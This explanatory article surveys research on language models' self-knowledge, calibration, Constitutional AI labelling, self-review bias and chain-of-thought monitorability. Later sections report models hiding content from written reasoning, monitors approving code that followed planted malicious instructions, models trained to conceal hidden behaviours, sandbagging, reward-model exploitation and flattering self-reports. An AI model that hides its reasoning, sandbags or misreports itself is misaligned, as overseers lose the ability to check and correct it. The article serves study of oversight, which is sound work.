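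When Ashuach and colleagues tested the classifiers only on questions where the models' results differed, those using the model's own activity did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. They had no advantage on mathematics. The advantage on factual questions grew in later layers of the network, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a stored fact. This is the best evidence here that the small effect of 2022 was real, at least for trivia. It also suggests that the effect was small because most of what makes a question answerable is common to all the models.

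A model could have a real self-advantage without inspecting its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a case study of how one model distinguishes entities it knows about from those it doesn't, and argues that a model can answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting, by using separate circuits that model its own abilities. Such circuits could still produce a useful P(IK).

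### Predicting behaviour

Other researchers have asked whether models can predict their own behavior. This is easier to separate from judging a question's difficulty, because there is often no right answer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses. For example, a model that would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should predict that the second character of its response would be "o". They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one and compared the two.

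Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's own. The models had no such advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer under pressure from the user, and they couldn't predict features of long responses such as stories or film reviews.

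Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate its next word and then work out the property it was asked about from that word, which would explain the failures on long responses. They describe P(IK) as a variant of their test. But a model needs more than a simulation of its answer to predict whether it will get a trivia question right, because that depends on facts about the world.

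Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a much more negative conclusion about broader behaviour. They tested 12 model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to a user's objections, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task. Each model had to predict how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations. Even when it saw the exact test questions, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the same model made predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the researchers used other models' predictions about themselves.

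The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was more flattering answers. Its predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than when it was asked about AI agents in general. Training a model on its own past behaviour improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing an earlier version of itself.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model may already be computing its next word when it predicts the second character, but no single computation contains the rate at which it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports evidence of self-knowledge on a task between these extremes. Models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers.

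When Blandfort and Pawar measured models' accuracy on different academic subjects, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so a P(IK) estimate based on perfect self-knowledge would improve little on one based on a subject's general difficulty. Self-knowledge could help more on individual questions, since the models that Ashuach and colleagues tested differed on about a fifth of the factual ones.

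### Predicting success on harder tasks

Users of commercial models can't add a value head, so studies of these models usually ask them directly whether they know an answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, and separately asked for the answers. Their figures imply that GPT 5.2 said yes for 95% of the questions it got right, but also for 77% of those it got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 84% and 53%. Gemini 3 Flash had the best match of the three between its yes-or-no answers and its results, at 91%, mainly because it got most questions right and nearly always said yes. It said yes for 88% of the questions it got wrong.

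Models are also overconfident about programming. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and ranking improved.

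Barkan and colleagues then offered models nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could do half of them. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and made much more money, mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than getting better at telling which ones they could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and roughly broke even. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

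Training a model to judge whether it can solve a problem can work considerably better than just asking it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger model. As in P(IK) training, the labels came from repeated attempts, here five per problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions generally worked best, and left the models' ability to solve problems intact. Models trained directly on the labels alone kept, on average, only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the whole model, but their P(IK) experiments didn't compare its ability to solve problems before and after training.

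Yang and colleagues also tested whether the decisions only reflect how hard a problem is in general. They gave 722 programming problems to models trained to make these decisions on mathematics or science, and used another model, OLMoE, to measure general difficulty. The decisions still correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success, but with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the model's own. This suggests the models have some knowledge of their own abilities on an unfamiliar task, though a single comparison model is a rough measure of general difficulty.

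Park and colleagues taught models invented facts, then used real trivia to train the models to recognise what they knew. They found that the models also got better at recognising which invented facts they had learned. Familiarity from pretraining can't explain that improvement, because the facts were made up.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them all. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average stated probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, but it settled nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had stated 0.5 every time.

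The model's ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of settling, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. Even so, a mathematician choosing which conjectures to try first would have done well to follow the model's order while ignoring its percentages.

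How the model chose the problems may exaggerate its overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, but estimates 55% for half of them and 5% for the other half. Its estimates are right on average. But if it lists only problems that it rates at 50% or more, every estimate on the list will be 55%, and the model will look 25 points overconfident. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model whose estimates were well calibrated at every level would have settled at least half of the conjectures it listed.

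The model also stated its confidence in words and had no P(IK) training, so its poor calibration doesn't show that the 2022 method fails on research problems. That method requires many similar problems on which the model's successes and failures are already known, and nine solved conjectures are far too few.

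## What the findings mean for honesty and oversight

Self-knowledge interested Kadavath and colleagues mainly as a step towards honest AI systems. They use "honesty" as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas, which they don't present as a precise taxonomy:

- Truthfulness: giving factually accurate information, which includes finding and using sources correctly.
- Calibration: giving probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true.
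- Self-knowledge: knowing what it knows, and accurately predicting its own behaviour and reasoning.
- Explainability: revealing its "thinking" completely and faithfully.
- Non-deceptiveness: not learning to lie, for example because the people who rate its answers prefer pleasant misconceptions.

The 2022 experiments cover parts of three aspects of honesty, namely truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues regard self-knowledge as a prerequisite for honesty. A model without it can't hedge usefully, because adding "I'm not sure" to every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

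A model can estimate whether it knows an answer without telling the user. The largest model's P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was only 18% for the question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, but nothing in the method puts that score in the text the model writes. The model could answer "Wyoming" as flatly as it would answer "George Washington" to a question about the first president, and a user couldn't tell the guess from the fact. To make the answer honest, developers would have to train the model to state its estimate. Kadavath and colleagues hoped their results would help with this, but they didn't attempt it.

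Kadavath and coauthors also point out that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what people say. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, so a high P(True) could mean that an answer is true or only that people would call it true. If the answer key of a trivia set repeats a popular myth, a model that rejects the myth will be marked wrong. TruthfulQA helps a little because its answer key marks common misconceptions as wrong, but human writing contains the corrections too. No answer key covers the harder cases, where an AI system knows something that people don't know or have got wrong.

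The tests also don't cover deliberate deception. A model that had learned to present its wrong answers as correct would give them a high P(True). The finding that self-evaluation improves with model size therefore applies only to models that aren't trying to mislead anyone.

### Who can check whom?

Because models had improved faster at checking answers than at producing them, Kadavath and colleagues hoped that models could supervise themselves and each other. Developers now typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

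In 2022, larger models were better at judging answers, and smaller models' answers were easier to judge. Checking is therefore easiest when a large model judges a small one's answers and hardest when a small model judges a large one's.

That is a problem for any supervisor weaker than the system it supervises, which may one day include people. But the experiment is only a rough guide to human oversight. The largest model had 65 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all the questions had known answers. The judging models also had to answer immediately, whereas a person can look things up, run the code or spend a week on the problem.

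One way to avoid a weak supervisor is to use a model about as capable as the one it supervises, possibly the same model.

### Constitutional AI: confidence as a training label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used model supervision to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels identifying harmful responses. The human guidance consisted of short written principles (the "constitution") and a few examples.

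In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful responds to a request designed to provoke a harmful response. It then criticises its response using one of 16 principles and rewrites it. The researchers train a pretrained model on the rewritten responses.

In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each prompt. The researchers give a separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B), and ask it which response is less harmful. They rescale the probabilities it assigns to the two letters to add up to 1, so 0.45 for (A) and 0.15 for (B) become a label of 0.75 in favour of (A). They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with human comparisons of helpfulness. A preference model learns from all these labels to score responses, and reinforcement learning then trains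 the assistant to write responses that score highly.

Bai and colleagues cited the 2022 calibration result as their reason to expect these probabilities to be well calibrated. Using the probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, and the team suspected that good calibration was the reason. They also checked calibration on comparisons they had written themselves and found it reasonable.

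Rounding preference labels to 0 or 1 does harm. In a standard preference model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first is better. A label of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a difference of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If that label is rounded to 1, the corresponding difference is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the feedback model found the choice nearly even.

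Bai and colleagues also had a feedback model reason step by step before choosing between two responses. On 438 test comparisons, reasoning made larger models considerably more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, and the model gave that response a probability close to 100%. These probabilities were used as training labels, and they no longer showed how close the choice had been. An assistant trained on the uncorrected labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more.

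A limit of 60% keeps the difference in scores below about 0.4 but doesn't restore calibration, because a clear-cut choice and a doubtful one can both end up at 60%. Averaging over several separate rounds of reasoning would recover some of the lost information. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the poor calibration, because the researchers also replaced the pretrained feedback model with one trained by RLHF for these labels, and RLHF can damage calibration by itself.

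Crowdworkers judged the finished assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human labels of harm, though overtrained ones became preachy or fell back on stock phrases. This is good evidence that a model's choices can replace human labels of harm. But the calibration check compared the model's choices with the researchers' own opinions about which response was better, so here too a choice counted as correct if it matched what people said.

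In the first stage, the model's critiques of its own responses were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten responses were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. A model can evidently improve a response without correctly describing what was wrong with it.

The contribution statement credits Yuntao Bai with most of the experiments. It credits Kadavath with the systems for combining sampling, prompting and evaluation, which were among the project's main tools, and with taking part in the discussions that produced the main ideas. He also coauthored Anthropic's 2022 papers on training a helpful and harmless assistant and on red teaming (deliberately provoking a model into harmful behaviour), and a 2023 paper on moral self-correction.

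### When a model reviews its own work

The feedback model in Constitutional AI judged responses in a separate prompt, but coding agents now often review their own work in the same conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to see whether this makes them more lenient.

In one experiment, a model wrote code to fix a software problem and rated how likely the code was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's tests. When the model rated its code in a new conversation, with the code included in the user's message, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the user asked for the rating as a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. This means the share of pairs in which the model rated faulty code above working code rose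 from about 1% to 11%.

This resembles the chat-format bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. If the bias had raised every rating equally, AUROC would have stayed the same, but it fell because the models overrated mainly their faulty code.

When the code came from another model, presenting it as the judge's own earlier message left the AUROC at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the bias. What the prompt stated about authorship also made little difference. In a test on insecure code, telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code and the code appeared as its own earlier output.

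A developer who tests a monitor only on code from other models could therefore miss the problem completely. The problem can also be much more serious than a few points of AUROC. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions planted in the project. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably help.

The remedy is much the same as for the chat-format bias, which is to put the work into a new conversation before asking for a judgement. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is still unclear how large the bias is in agents that work for hours.

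### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A supervisor who can read a model's reasoning doesn't have to rely on the model's assessment of itself, if the model actually used that reasoning to reach its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether it did, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Kadavath is one of about 30 authors, but Tamera Lanham carried out all the experiments, and the paper credits him only as part of a large group that provided models, infrastructure or other support.

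The researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it, inserted a mistake into it, or replaced it with rows of dots, then observed the effect on the answers.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find what share of everyone owns at least four. It worked out 24% of 30% and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued to 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, so the reasoning did affect this answer.

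How much it mattered varied greatly between tasks. The last column shows how often cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, averaged over the points at which the researchers cut it:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
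| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On ARC Easy the model's answer was almost always fixed before it wrote any reasoning. On LogiQA its answer often depended on the reasoning, though this barely improved its accuracy.

Adding dots before the answer didn't raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come just from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words.

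Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. A likely explanation is that a model that can already solve a problem doesn't need the written steps. The tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, though Lanham and colleagues describe lower dependence as less faithful reasoning. Reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still correctly describe how it got there, and nobody had an independent record of the model's internal process to check it against.

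Size also seems to matter less in later models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, where faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. It also cites a finding that when reasoning models use a hint, they mention it only 1% to 20% of the time.

Since then, models have become much better at solving problems without writing anything down. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that when AISI tested models on mathematics problems without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to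 keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) similarly expect monitoring models through their written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains.

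Visible reasoning is still useful on problems that a model can't solve without it, because the answer has to depend on the written steps. But the set of such problems is shrinking, and a monitor can't assume that the text includes everything important to a decision.

### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach is to train models to describe themselves accurately. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started with one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and trained 682 variants with known behaviours. One variant downplayed fire risks, and another mentioned tidal pools in every context. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of the variants describe its behaviour when asked.

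AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and are trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified a model's hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The investigator had ten guesses for each model, so it was less accurate than 59% may suggest.

The models needed to learn little, which is the more interesting result for self-knowledge. Even a minimal adapter had some success, and Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contained the information and the adapter mostly drew it out. In tests on three Qwen models, the share of correct reports rose with model size from 38% to 77% with the adapter but stayed below 10% without it. The rodeo example shows the same gap between what a model's internal state contains and what its words convey.

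The adapter also makes models report behaviours they don't have. For example, with the adapter, two models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, reported it in 33.0% of responses, but AuditBench models that didn't sandbag also reported it in 15.8%. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such report should raise that to only about 19%.

The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that the base model already had before adapter training. Models reported these 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its responses reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, but it never stated their shared aim of getting a high score.
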